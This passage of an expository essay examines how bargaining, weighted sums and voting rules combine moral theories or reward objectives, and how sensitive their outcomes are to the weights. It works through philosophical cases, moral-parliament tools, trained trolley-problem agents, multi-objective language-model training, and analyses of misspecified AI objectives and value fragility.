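With more issues, the outcome changes in smaller steps. Suppose there are ten issues. On the first, component A has 1 point at stake and B has 10, on the second A has 2 and B has 9, and so on up to the tenth, where A has 10 and B has 1. At equal weights, maximizing the weighted sum of these points gives each component the five issues it cares about most, worth 40 of its 55 points. If the weights shift to 60/40 in A's favor, A wins one more issue and B drops to 34 points, a loss of 11% of B's range. With only one issue and equal stakes, the same rule would give A everything at 60/40.

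In "Moral Trade" (2015), Toby Ord looks at similar exchanges between people. As Kaczmarek and colleagues describe it, the paper concerns people with different moral views who would both gain by coordinating. Each side has to get something it values more, by its own standards, than what it gives up, so the sides don't need a common scale. Jenny's trade would still work if we multiplied all the utilitarian scores by a thousand, because utilitarianism would still have 19 times as much at stake on the money as on the killing.

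Theories can also trade different kinds of resources. Lloyd imagines Kathleen, who is choosing both a career and where to donate. One of her theories implies that the world most needs climate researchers, and the other that it most needs donations to global health. If each theory owns a share of her time and money, the health theory can trade its share of her working hours for the climate theory's share of her money. Kathleen then spends more of her career on climate research than her credence alone would suggest, and gives all her spare money to global health.

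Lloyd adds that this deal may fail if climate research is only open to people who work at it full-time. The climate theory would then have to buy all of the health theory's hours, and its budget might be too small. In that case Kathleen would work as a software developer and split her donations by credence. Since the climate theory's budget grows with her credence in it, a small rise in credence could make the purchase possible and change her career. So outcomes can still jump when the goods are indivisible, even if the theories can trade.

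### When there is nothing to trade

In Torn Up, Jane's two theories have nothing to trade, even across many donations of the same kind. If each theory values every dollar equally, no exchange of dollars between donations can be an improvement according to both. The frontier therefore stays straight, and the weighted sum still flips at the break-even credence.

Most agents probably have some disagreements of each kind, and bundling them can make the outcome *more* sensitive on the issues left over after trading. Suppose Jenny has a second budget to divide between two new causes, one favoured by each theory, and each theory gains 20 points if its cause gets the whole budget. If she settles all three decisions together, the theories trade the first two issues as before, for a gain of 19 each. The weighted Nash rule then gives the utilitarian cause 50% of the second budget at 50/50, but 79% at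 60/40. If she settled the second budget separately, the utilitarian cause would get only 60% of it at 60/40.

This happens because the rule divides the total gains 60/40. The first two issues together give each theory a fixed 19 points, so only the split of the second budget can change. The common-sense theory's total gain falls from 29 to 23.2, or 14.5% of its range, compared with 10% if Jenny settled everything separately. That is still well above the 16 points it would get from separate decisions at 60/40. Bundling raises both payoffs, but it makes them steadier only if the trades cover most of what the theories disagree about.

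### The problem of small worlds

At 60/40, Jenny's second budget splits 60/40 or 79/21 depending on whether she considers it together with the other two choices. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this dependence on how decisions are bundled the *problem of small worlds*. In principle, an agent should consider every decision of its life at once, but nobody can do that. A usable theory therefore has to give roughly the same result for a smaller bundle as for the full set. No smaller bundle is privileged, so this has to hold for many different bundles, and under the Nash rule it doesn't.

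Hänni and Popper (2023), in *Constraints on rational decision-making under moral uncertainty*, explain how bargaining separately over each decision can lead an agent to weigh theories inconsistently. Suppose two theories have equal credence and the fallback gives each a payoff of zero. The first decision is between options worth (1, 0) and (0, 1) to the two theories, and the second is between options worth (2, 0) and (0, 1). The Nash rule recommends a fair coin toss for each. The first toss maximizes a weighted sum of payoffs only if a point for each theory counts equally, and the second only if a point for theory 2 counts twice as much as a point for theory 1. Both tosses therefore maximize the same weighted sum only if it gives both theories zero weight.

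Because the exchange rates differ, both theories can gain by trading. The two tosses give theory 1 an expected payoff of 1.5 and theory 2 an expected payoff of 1. If theory 2 instead gets its way on the first decision and has a 10% chance of getting its way on the second, the expected payoffs rise to 1.8 and 1.1.

Hänni and Popper conclude that the Nash rule isn't a rational way to make more than one decision. But they say that in a case like Jenny's, it gives a Pareto-optimal result if the agent takes the decisions together. Their argument therefore counts against bargaining over one decision at a time, but leaves open how the agent should bargain over several at once. Pareto optimality is also a weak requirement, since an agent who commits to one favourite theory for life and ignores all the others meets it too.

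Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think MEC has no direct counterpart to this problem, as long as the theories agree that the issues are separable. That is correct if the agent uses one fixed scale throughout. For example, on the scale in Jenny's table, the weighted sum picks the same package whether she settles the choices separately or together.

It isn't correct under narrow normalization if Jenny settles the choices separately, because the theory with more credence then determines both. At 51/49, she kills the one and funds the extinction work, which gives (10, −10). At 49/51, she does the opposite, which gives (−10, 10). If she normalized over the four packages, she would choose (9, 9) at either credence. Kaczmarek and colleagues mention the same weakness in normalized versions of MEC, citing an unpublished manuscript by Lloyd. For an agent with unsteady credences, this weakness is worse than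 the Nash rule's, because the Nash outcome moves gradually when Jenny settles the choices separately.

### Which decisions belong together

Plant listed "How grand are the bargains?" among the open questions for his internal-bargaining approach. In their later paper, Plant, Kaczmarek and Lloyd propose an answer they call *decisionism*, inspired by the philosopher Brian Hedden. On this view, an agent's options are the plans the agent can decide on now. Almost anyone can decide on one of Jenny's four packages, so she should consider them together and choose (9, 9). People can almost never decide on a complete plan for the rest of their lives, unless they are about to die, so the bundle is nearly always smaller than that.

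Kaczmarek and colleagues admit that the details depend on what it takes to be able to decide something, and describe themselves as cautiously optimistic. Decisionism gives a non-arbitrary reason to consider Jenny's two choices together, but it is less helpful for determining how many further choices to include. Most people could also decide today what to give next year, or make a rough plan for the next ten years. And two donors with the same credences and money could get different advice because one is better at planning ahead.

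In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one version of MEC, because of the problem of small worlds and the objection about tossing a coin for the whole pot. They thought the best argument against this verdict was that the Nash rule is less prone to fanaticism. They still favoured MEC in the abstract of their 2023 working paper. But Kaczmarek and colleagues quote the version published in 2024 as saying that bargaining is not obviously superior to MEC and "neither is it clearly inferior".

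The published version reaches its milder verdict without withdrawing either objection. That verdict seems better supported, at least as a comparison with versions of MEC that normalize each decision separately, since those also have a small-worlds problem.

### Deals over time

Lloyd lets theories make contracts about future decisions. In a case called "Priorities", an agent has 100 units to spend now on D or E, and will have another 100 to spend later on E or F. Theory 1 values a unit of D at 10, E at 2 and F at 1. Theory 2 values F at 10, E at 2 and D at 1. The agent gives each theory 50% credence. If each theory spends its own half of each budget, each scores 750. If they agree to spend the whole first budget on D and the whole second budget on F, each scores 1,100.

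Both theories rank this deal above spending separately at any credence between about 11% and 89%. How much the deal changes with credences depends on the bargaining rule. The unweighted Nash product selects exactly this deal from about 20% to 80%. Lloyd's own rule, which picks the midpoint of the acceptable deals, changes the deal as soon as credences move away from 50/50. At 60/40 in favour of theory 1, it moves about 11 units of the second budget from F to E.

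The agent's credences may also change partway through a deal over time. Suppose the agent has spent the first budget on D, which theory 1 favored, and then comes to doubt theory 2. Lloyd thinks theory 2's claim on the second budget should shrink, because the "dead hand" of past credences shouldn't govern the agent. To decide what to do now, the agent reconstructs the bargain over all its choices so far, and a theory that has lost credence has less bargaining power in it.

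In this reconstruction of Priorities, small changes in credence don't affect the allocation under the Nash product. If credence in theory 2 falls from 50% to 40%, the second budget still goes entirely to F. If it falls to 5%, about three-quarters of the second budget goes to E, even though theory 2 gave up its half of the first budget in exchange for F.

Lloyd treats new evidence about the facts in the same way, which can leave a theory with less than it was promised. In a case called "Risk", a second budget of 100 units has only a 20% chance of arriving. If it does, theory 2 would like to spend its half on something that theory 1 thinks is terrible. Theory 1 therefore lets theory 2 choose how to spend the whole first budget, and in return theory 2 promises to spend about 25 units of its half of any second budget on what theory 1 wants. Theory 1 would then control about 75 of the 100 units.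 But if the money arrives, Lloyd says the agent should follow the deal the theories would have made had they known it was coming, which gives theory 1 only about 55.

That defeats the purpose of insurance. Theory 1's expected score is 0 with no contract and about 36 if the agent honours the contract. If the agent always revises the contract once the money arrives, the score is about −33, which is worse than having no contract. Lloyd is surely right that a theory the agent has abandoned shouldn't keep its old power, but theories have much less reason to make deals about an uncertain future if the agent recalculates every deal when it learns more.

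Hänni and Popper find a similar loss in a version of My Favourite Theory that lets the favourite change. Early decisions may matter little under the current favourite and a great deal under its successor, while later decisions matter more under the old favourite. A trade would be better according to both theories, but the rule bases each decision only on the current favourite.

### Weights that follow predictions

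An agent can avoid some of these conflicts by building changes in weight into the original deal. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considers two parties who build a machine to act for both of them but disagree about the facts. He proves that a policy is Pareto optimal only if, for some starting weights, it always chooses the action that maximises

w_A × P_A × E_A + w_B × P_B × E_B

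Here w_A is A's starting weight, P_A is the probability, under A's beliefs, of everything the machine has observed so far given its actions, and E_A is A's expected utility under those same beliefs. The terms for B are defined the same way. So the machine's priorities shift towards the party whose beliefs better predicted what the machine observed. If the parties have the same beliefs, P_A and P_B are always equal, so the relative weights never change and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's weighted sum.

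Critch's example is a robot that divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice is 90% sure the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure it will look green. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. If it always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20.

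If the weights start at 50/50 and the robot sees red, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, which is 90/10 after rescaling. Giving Alice the whole cake now scores 27, and cutting it in half scores 20. No fixed weights can produce this policy, because the robot would halve the cake if both weights were between one third and two thirds, and otherwise favour the same person whatever colour it saw.

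Both parties have reason to accept such a large swing in power because each expects to benefit. Before the robot looks, Alice expects her weight afterwards to average 82% (0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 10%), and Bob expects the same for his.

Weaker disagreements shift the weights less. If Alice were only 60% sure of red and Bob only 60% sure of green, seeing red would move the weights to 60/40, and the robot would still halve the cake. But the shifts accumulate, so a second observation that favoured Alice just as much would move the weights to 69/31, and she would get the whole cake.

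Critch's theorem gives a rule for how the weights should change, but not for what their starting values should be. As he notes, a machine that serves one party and ignores the other is also Pareto optimal. The theorem also assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Bob had seen something that Alice hadn't, she might want to learn from him instead of betting against him.

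Hänni and Popper suggest that moral theories make predictions about the agent's moral intuitions, so there is something to bet on even though utilitarians and Kantians can agree about all the ordinary facts. For example, a theory on which animals matter might predict that someone who kills an animal will feel some guilt, while a theory on which they don't might predict none. Using a later version of the theorem by Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), they argue that a rational agent should act as if it were maximising expected choiceworthiness and updating its credences on its intuitions. Each theory's weight then rises or falls according to how well it predicted those intuitions.

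On this view, a change in credence that follows from the theories' predictions doesn't break the original deal, because the deal already provided for it. But the agent has to avoid counting the same evidence twice. Suppose a feeling of guilt is 60% likely on one theory and 40% likely on another, and the agent treats each occurrence as independent evidence. After ten occurrences, credences that started at 50/50 would be about 98/2. Hänni and Popper point out that someone who feels it would be wrong to eat meat at dinner learns little from feeling the same about a late-night snack. A theory that gives animals no moral weight can attribute both feelings to a single bias, and should then lose credence after the first feeling but hardly any more after the second.

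## What happened when these rules were run

The examples so far can be worked out by hand. Several groups have also written software that applies these rules, then changed the weights and recorded the results. These mostly fit the theory, but much of what the groups found is due to the options and scales the designers chose.

### A parliament for charity budgets

Rethink Priorities released its Moral Parliament Tool in 2024. A user picks some worldviews, gives each a number of delegates, and chooses a rule for dividing a budget between projects. A worldview's score for a project depends on the project's *scale* (how much good it would do if everything it achieved counted fully) and on how much of that good counts under that worldview.

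In *Moral Parliament Tool for Allocating Healthcare Resources*, Clatterbuck, Fischer and colleagues modeled how delegates representing six invented worldviews would divide a local government's COVID-19 grant between five projects. One worldview, Rule of Rescue, puts people in immediate danger first. Another, Social Engineer, focuses on the health of future societies. With equal numbers of delegates for each worldview and constant returns, the rules produced very different allocations.

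| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum (MEC) | Everything to vaccine research |
| My Favourite Theory | No result, because all six worldviews tie |
| Borda voting (points by rank) | Everything to vaccine outreach |
| Approval voting | Vaccine research and vaccine outreach only |
| Moral Marketplace | Spread over several projects, with nothing for mask mandates |
| Maximin (best result for the least satisfied worldview) | A very even split |

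The tool's Moral Marketplace lets each worldview spend its own share, and a separate option, Nash bargaining, lets the worldviews trade starting from that allocation.

When Clatterbuck and colleagues added more Social Engineers and Utilitarians, nearly all the rules favoured vaccine research. They found the bargaining methods "more resistant to change", because minority worldviews still controlled part of the budget. This follows from the rule, since if each of those two worldviews goes from one delegate to two, the other four worldviews' combined share of the budget falls from two thirds to a half, which they can still spend as they like. The weighted sum had already given everything to vaccine research, so adding delegates who favoured it couldn't show what shift in delegates would change its allocation.

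In a second case, on maternal health, most worldviews gave very similar scores to a campaign against child marriage and a programme to enrol girls in school, with the campaign usually slightly ahead. Under constant returns, a worldview spends its whole share of the budget on its top project, even if the runner-up is almost as good. So under a proportional rule, a small change in the number of delegates has only a small effect, but a tiny change in one worldview's scores can move its whole share to a different project.

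### Farm animals and a choice of units

In another version of the tool, Rethink Priorities built a parliament around the moral weights of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and had it divide money between four charities. One of them, Heifer International, gives farm animals to poor families, so it scores lower under a worldview that counts the animals' welfare. The table shows three of the worldviews and their scores.

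| Worldview | MiracleFeet (club foot) | Malaria prevention | Heifer International | Contraception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GiveWell | 1,299 | 1,106 | 826 | 454 |
| Farmed animals | 1,169 | 998 | 366 | 419 |
| Income-focused | 3,633 | 3,050 | 8,183 | 1,086 |

In a parliament of only GiveWell delegates, with diminishing returns, Heifer gets about 18% of the money under the weighted sum. Adding an equal number of animal-focused delegates lowers that share, and switching to maximin lowers it further. If returns follow a square root, the calculation reproduces the 18% and gives about 11% and 5% for the other two cases.

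Under the weighted sum, moving half of the parliament to a new worldview cuts Heifer's share of the budget by only seven percentage points. Diminishing returns explain part of this. MiracleFeet also ranks first under both worldviews, so with constant returns it would get the whole budget however the delegates were divided. Under maximin, by contrast, a single animal-focused delegate would cut Heifer's share from 18% to 5%, and adding more would change nothing. This is because every charity scores lower under the animal-focused worldview than under GiveWell's, so the animal-focused score is always the one that maximin maximizes.

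The income-focused worldview gives ten times GiveWell's weight to increases in consumption. If we mix it with GiveWell's worldview and assume constant returns, the weighted sum moves the whole budget from MiracleFeet to Heifer once income-focused delegates make up more than about 9% of the parliament. But we could describe the same worldview by keeping GiveWell's weight on consumption and dividing its weights on death and disability by ten. All the worldview's scores would then be a tenth as large, its ranking of the charities would stay the same, and the break-even point would be 51%. The choice of description doesn't affect the Moral Marketplace, which gives Heifer exactly the income-focused delegates' share of the budget either way.

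### Trolley problems for a trained agent

In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman trained agents to act on two moral theories at once. The agents moved around small grids in which a runaway trolley was heading for X people. Harm to anyone counted under the utilitarian theory, but only harm the agent caused counted under the deontological theory. Training covered a wide range of credences in the two theories, so a designer could later change the credences without retraining the agent.

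One of the two rules compared, *variance voting*, is a weighted sum with variance normalization on a broad scale, so a dilemma with ten people on the track counts for more than one with two.

In *Nash voting*, each theory gets an equal budget of votes and spends them for or against actions as the episode goes on. The agent multiplies each theory's votes by its credence in that theory and takes the action with the highest total. The name comes from Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only its own. The rule is unrelated to the Nash bargaining solution, since it has no disagreement point and doesn't multiply gains together.

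In the classic dilemma, the agent can divert the trolley so that it hits one person instead of X people. Diverting it scores −1 on both theories, while doing nothing scores −X on the utilitarian theory and 0 on the deontological one. Under Nash voting, both theories used their whole voting budgets whatever the stakes, so the theory with more credence always won.

Variance voting did respond to the stakes. We can use the payoffs to estimate how much if we treat the dilemma as a single choice and assume that X is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10. The table shows how much credence the utilitarian theory then needs before the agent diverts the trolley.

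| Rule and options | 2 people on the track | 10 people on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Nash voting | 50% | 50% |
| Variance voting | 84% | 37% |
| Variance voting with a "doomsday" option | 97% | 78% |

The last row adds an option that neither theory would choose. It harms a large number of people and scores −300 on the utilitarian theory and −10 on the deontological one. Ecoffet and Lehman found that in many cases, making this option available changed the trained agent's choice from diverting the trolley to doing nothing. The extra option widens the utilitarian scale more than the deontological one, just as the hopeless rat experiments widened the all-species view's scale in Abdullah's case. Ecoffet and Lehman note that the agent could delete an option this obviously bad, but they don't see how to extend that fix to more complicated cases. Nash voting gave the same results with or without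 the option.

Nash voting did much worse when a compromise was available. In the "double" trolley problem, the agent can push a large man in front of the trolley, divert it into two people, or do nothing. These options score −1, −2 and −X on the utilitarian theory and −4, −1 and 0 on the deontological one. Diverting the trolley is not the best option under either theory but is tolerable under both. Apart from minor artefacts of training, Nash voting never chose it, because the theory with more credence could always outvote the other and secure its highest-scoring option.

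Variance voting chose the compromise when the credences were fairly close, and did so more often as X rose. Under the same assumption about X, the payoffs imply that variance voting diverts the trolley when credence in the utilitarian theory is between 15% and 81% with ten people on the track, and between 58% and 81% with three. The actual Nash bargaining solution, with each theory's worst outcome as the fallback, would also divert the trolley in the ten-person case when that credence is between 25% and 89%.

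The failures of Nash voting came partly from how much information the theories had. When an agent faced two successive dilemmas and didn't know the stakes of the second, its theories saved some votes if the first was minor, so the stakes began to affect the vote. When Ecoffet and Lehman trained each theory against an opponent it couldn't identify in advance, the agent sometimes compromised. These results resemble the gains from bundling decisions, but here the theories compete over a budget without making deals.

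The trained agents were also unstable. Ecoffet and Lehman often had trouble getting Nash voting to settle on an equilibrium, and some of the boundaries between its actions were ragged. If such an agent changed its action after a small shift in credence, a designer couldn't be sure whether the voting rule or the training had caused the change.

### Thirty-four countries and one parameter

Lera-Leri and colleagues combined the values of whole countries, but the same arithmetic would work for the values of one agent. Their rules range from minimising total disagreement (p = 1), which favours the majority, to minimising the largest disagreement (p = ∞).

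One study used European Values Study data from 34 countries to estimate how strongly each country prefers religiosity to permissiveness. A score above 0.5 means the country puts religiosity first. The study then computed the consensus twice, once with equal weights and once with weights proportional to population.

| p | Equal weights | Population weights | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.504 | 0.444 | 0.060 |
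| 2 | 0.535 | 0.495 | 0.040 |
| 3 | 0.548 | 0.521 | 0.027 |
| ∞ | 0.580 | 0.580 | 0 |

At p = 1 and p = 2, weighting by population puts permissiveness first, mainly because Germany, France and Great Britain prefer it. At p = 3 and above, religiosity stays first.

The huge change in weights moved the consensus by at most 6% of the scale. The ranking flipped at p = 1 because the equal-weight result was only 0.004 above the midpoint. If that result had been 0.6, the same movement would not have changed the ranking. At p = 3, the consensus on whether parenthood by homosexual couples promotes permissiveness is −0.029 with equal weights and +0.015 with population weights. This is an exception to Lera-Leri and colleagues' claim that all the consensus values follow the same trend under both sets of weights once p is at least 3.

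A high p also makes the result depend heavily on a few members. At p = ∞, the consensus is halfway between the two most extreme countries. Georgia is the highest at 0.94, so the lowest must be at about 0.22. If Georgia moved to 0.84 and remained the highest, the consensus would fall from 0.58 to 0.53. That is almost as big a change as reweighting all 34 countries produced at p = 1.

A second data set shows how p = 1 can produce jumps. In 2020, residents of a Dutch municipality gave their views on six options for energy policy, and Lera-Leri and colleagues estimated which of five values each of 795 participants connected with each option. Each answer was coded as 1 for yes or 0 for no. The most popular connection had the support of 45.2% of participants. At p = 1 the consensus on it was 0, because the rule follows the majority, and another five points of support would have moved it to 1. At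 p = 2 the consensus was the average, 0.452, which changes gradually with support. At p = ∞ the consensus was 0.5 for every connection, because at least one person had taken each side, so it did not show which connections people made.

Abia Alonso, Serramia and Alonso (2025), in *Finding Our Moral Values*, describe this as the only published method for aggregating value systems. They recommend an intermediate p when, for example, poorer citizens are under-represented, but admit that the right p is hard to find. They also warn that consensus on values doesn't guarantee consensus on the decisions that follow from them. That matters for reweighting too, since a policymaker who only looks at which value ranks first would draw opposite conclusions from 0.504 and 0.444.

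### Models trained on several rewards

Developers often train AI models on a weighted sum of several rewards, such as accuracy, clarity and brevity. *Objective-Behavior Alignment* (2026) warns that small adjustments to the weights can drastically change behaviour, citing 2022 work by Vamplew and colleagues. It attributes this partly to badly designed reward functions.

In *SURF*, Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026) studied how the solution moves along the Pareto frontier at an uneven speed as a developer sweeps the weight from 0 to 1, much as Das and Dennis described. Their method estimates this speed and then chooses unevenly spaced weights that give evenly spaced results. In tests on simple choice problems, simulated control tasks and language models, it covered the frontier more evenly than the methods they compared it with.

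In the reinforcement learning problems they analyse, the solution moves continuously. But these problems include a *KL penalty*, which charges the model for moving its probabilities away from those of a reference model, and the continuity comes from that penalty. Suppose a model has two possible answers, one worth 1 on reward A and 0 on reward B, and the other the reverse. If the reference model gives each answer half the time, w is the weight on reward A and β is the strength of the penalty, then the trained model gives A's favourite answer with probability

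1 / (1 + e^(−(2w − 1)/β))

| Strength of the penalty (β) | Probability at 51/49 | Probability at 60/40 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.5% | 55% |
| 0.1 | 55% | 88% |
| 0.01 | 88% | Almost 100% |

When the weights are 50/50, the probability is 50% whatever the penalty. Shifting the weights by one point moves the probability by half a point with a strong penalty and by 38 points with a weak one. The larger change is technically continuous, but a user would see a jump. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) proves a related result. With a weak enough penalty, a model trained on one set of weights concentrates on the answers that are best for those weights. If other weights favour a different answer, the model performs worse under them than a system that picks its answers after learning which weights apply.

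Long training can have the same effect as a weak penalty. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, analyse training steps that each penalise distance from the current model, which changes with each step. In the example with two answers, a hundred steps of size 1 have the same effect as a single penalty with β = 0.01. A tiny advantage in the weighted total therefore accumulates until one answer dominates.

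They also show that a small step improves a reward only if that reward has a positive covariance with the weighted total, meaning it tends to be high when the total is high. Each reward therefore has its own break-even weight. For example, if two rewards vary equally and have a correlation of −0.5, each improves only if its weight is above one third, and training makes it worse below that. The correlations depend on what the model currently tends to write, so the break-even weights can change during training even if the developer keeps the actual weights fixed.

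Lu and Jiang tested nine ways of combining rewards for accuracy, brevity and clarity, including a plain weighted sum and Nash-MTL, which uses Nash bargaining to choose the direction of each training update. With both of these methods, accuracy fell on the small language model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base while brevity and clarity improved. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, trained in the same way, the weighted sum had the same problem, but Nash-MTL improved all three. The experiment did not vary the weights, so it doesn't show whether Nash-MTL responds more gradually to reweighting than the weighted sum does.

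The paper's own method keeps the weighted sum but raises a reward's weight whenever that reward's covariance with the training signal falls too low. On a set of maths problems, accuracy fell 10.1 percentage points from its peak with this method, compared with 14.9 without it.

The effect of a shift also depends on which rewards exchange weight. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) found that accuracy and clarity push a model in much the same direction, while brevity has a separate effect. Moving ten points of weight from accuracy to clarity would therefore probably change the model's behavior less than moving them from accuracy to brevity.

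Some developers avoid choosing weights altogether. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) treats the weights as an opponent that always emphasises whichever reward is doing worst, and looks for the model's best reply. This improved the worst-scoring reward compared with equal weights. (The paper calls its solution a Nash equilibrium, which again isn't Nash bargaining.)

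Other agents take the weights as an input, so a user can change them after training. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (2026) notes that such an agent still can't select solutions where the frontier bends inward if it uses a weighted sum.

### Where the smoothness came from

Outcomes changed gradually in these experiments only when the design made them do so. The cause was a reserved share of the budget or diminishing returns in the charity parliaments, averaging in the survey data, and the KL penalty in the language models. The trolley agents had none of these and had to pick a single action, so they switched abruptly from one action to another at each boundary, though a good compromise could keep the boundaries far apart.

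The designers also decided how much each worldview had at stake. Clatterbuck and colleagues gave all their projects the same scale so that differences in the results would reflect moral disagreement rather than doubts about cost-effectiveness. They call this assumption unrealistic, and it removes one of the main ways a minority worldview can dominate under a weighted sum. Rethink Priorities also used similar scales for the projects in *A Moral Parliament Tool for Distributing Movement Building Resources*, and the results are "quite sensitive" to that assumption. Rethink Priorities had no reliable data for setting better scales, so it doesn't endorse the model's conclusions.

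## How much is lost when the weights are slightly wrong

When an agent maximises a weighted total, a small error in the weights can change the whole outcome, but only if the competing options have nearly equal totals. The agent therefore loses little by that measure, even though its weights aren't exactly right. How reassuring this is depends on what makes an outcome good, and on whether the error is in the weights.

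### The loss bound

Let w be the right weights and w′ the weights an agent actually uses. Write w·u for the weighted total of the payoffs u. Let u(w) be the payoffs of the best option under the right weights, and u(w′) the payoffs of the option the agent picks. Judged by the right weights, the agent loses w·(u(w) − u(w′)), which *Error-Bounded Approximation of Pareto Fronts in Robot Planning Problems* (2022) calls the *regret* of w′ under w. The regret is never more than

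(w − w′)·(u(w) − u(w′))

The bound holds because, under w′, the agent's option scores at least as well as the option that is best under w, so w′·(u(w) − u(w′)) is zero or negative. Subtracting that number from the regret gives the expression above, which is therefore at least as large as the regret.

If payoffs run from 0 to 1, the loss can't exceed the sum of the errors in the individual weights. Suppose the right weights are 0.51 for cause A and 0.49 for cause B, and the agent swaps them. Each weight is off by 0.02, so the agent loses at most 0.04. On a straight frontier, it gives everything to B instead of A, and the total under the right weights falls from 0.51 to 0.49.

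This error is the worst possible for component A, whose payoff drops from 1 to 0. The overall loss is small only because component B's payoff rises from 0 to 1 and B has almost as much weight as A. If the weights are credences, the 0.02 is a weighted average of a loss of 1 if A's theory is true and a gain of 1 if B's theory is true.

Larger errors in the weights can cause large losses. An agent that uses weights of 49/51 loses 0.2 if the right weights are 60/40, and 0.98 if they are 99/1.

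On a smoothly curved frontier, small errors in the weights reduce the total even less. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) considers options that lie on part of a sphere. If we scale the right weights and the wrong weights to length 1 and they are then a distance ε apart, the regret is ε²/2. With two components, this part of the sphere is the quarter circle that square-root returns produce. When the right weights are 50/50, using 51/49 loses about 0.02% of the total and using 60/40 loses about 2%, so an error ten times as large loses about a hundred times as much.

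The robot-planning paper uses the same idea to avoid choosing weights in advance. Its method computes a short list of sets of weights. Whatever the right weights turn out to be, at least one set on the list has a regret below a known limit. On the quarter circle, five well-spaced plans are enough to stay within about 1.2% of the best total.

A small regret doesn't show that the weights are right, though. Suppose the grant-maker Abdullah should give the all-species view a weight of 20% but gives it 60%. He funds the disease project either way, so the error makes no difference. If the disease project withdraws, he funds the vegan leaflets instead of cash transfers, which score 6 points higher on the right weights. As the paper on heart transplants explains, a limit on regret for one set of options doesn't generally carry over to another, but a limit on the error in the weights does.

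*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) therefore tests methods for learning a person's priorities by measuring both the total error in the weights and the regret of the resulting decisions, as a fraction of what was at stake. The errors in the weights matter in their own right if someone reads the weights as a statement of how much each consideration matters to the person whose priorities were learned.

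### When every component is necessary

The bound assumes that a weighted total is the right way to judge the outcome, but sometimes one good thing can't make up for the absence of another. Suppose an agent divides one unit of resources into x₁ and x₂, and the true value is √(x₁·x₂), which is zero if either share is zero. An even split is best, with a value of 0.5.

If the agent maximises x₁^a × x₂^(1 − a), it sets x₁ equal to a. The result is worth √(a(1 − a)).

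| Weight used, a | True value | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0% |
| 0.6 | 0.490 | 2% |
| 0.9 | 0.300 | 40% |
| 0.99 | 0.099 | 80% |
| 1 | 0 | 100% |

A ten-point error still causes little loss, but the loss grows quickly as the second component's weight approaches zero. The bound still holds if we take logarithms, which turn the product into a weighted sum. But the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the bound now allows an infinite loss.

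Using the wrong formula can be much worse than using the wrong weights. An agent that maximises 0.51x₁ + 0.49x₂ has almost the right weights, but it puts everything into x₁ and gets a true value of zero. An agent that uses the product with a weight of 0.9 does far better, even though its weights are much further off.

### Leaving a component out

Leaving a component out is an extreme case of a wrong weight, since it sets the weight to zero. If the true value is a weighted total, the agent still does at least as well on the other components combined as it would with the correct weights, so it loses at most the missing component's weight times that component's range. For example, if a hundred components each have weight 0.01 and payoffs from 0 to 1, leaving one out lowers the total by at most 0.01. In the product example, leaving out one of the two components loses all the value.

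*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies this kind of omission. A person cares about several attributes of the world but gives a robot an objective that mentions only some of them. The attributes compete for limited resources. The paper proves that if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every unmentioned attribute ends up at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the robot could still lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in its objective.

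Their example is a system that recommends online content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four scores can add up to at most 100. The designers tell the system to maximise only revenue and engagement quality. Total value rises at first, then falls as the system takes resources away from diversity and well-being.

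The best outcome gives each of the four attributes a score of 5, for a total of 20. If no score can go below zero and the two mentioned attributes count equally, the system ends with about 7.1 on each of them and zero on the others. Leaving out half of what the designers care about therefore lowers the total by 29%, from 20 to about 14.1.

Losses can be much larger only if the missing attributes can fall much further. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the exact condition, which is roughly that if an attribute gets bad enough, no feasible gain in the others can make up for it. When that holds and a missing attribute has a low enough floor, optimising any such incomplete objective pushes total value below any given level. The condition fails on a straight frontier with equal weights, where a unit gained on one attribute offsets each unit lost on another.

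They also show that the person can do better by updating the robot's objective as the world changes, so leaving a component out does less damage if someone can add it later.

Other incomplete objectives don't fit this pattern. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) discusses Neth's suggestion that researchers also study objectives that respond to every attribute but are simpler than what people actually value. Such an objective can still combine the attributes incorrectly, as when the agent added x₁ and x₂ instead of multiplying them.

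### The argument that value is fragile

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by goals that inherit human morality reliably and in detail. The essay describes minds that have nearly everything humans value but lack one thing:

- A mind without boredom might replay a single excellent experience until the end of time.
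- A mind that cared about good feelings but not about what they refer to might feel that it had made a discovery or helped a friend without doing either.
- A mind that didn't value subjective experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them.

Yudkowsky doesn't think that every omission would be this bad, only that "more than one possible 'single blow'" would destroy all value.

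Each of these examples removes a component entirely, and the argument works only if that component is necessary. If novelty were one good among many in a weighted total, a future without it would be somewhat worse. It would be worthless only if nothing else could make up for endless repetition. It's plausible that nothing could make up for a lack of consciousness, but this is less obvious for boredom. The examples also don't show that the weights have to be exact, since a mind that valued novelty slightly too little would presumably repeat itself only a little more than it should.

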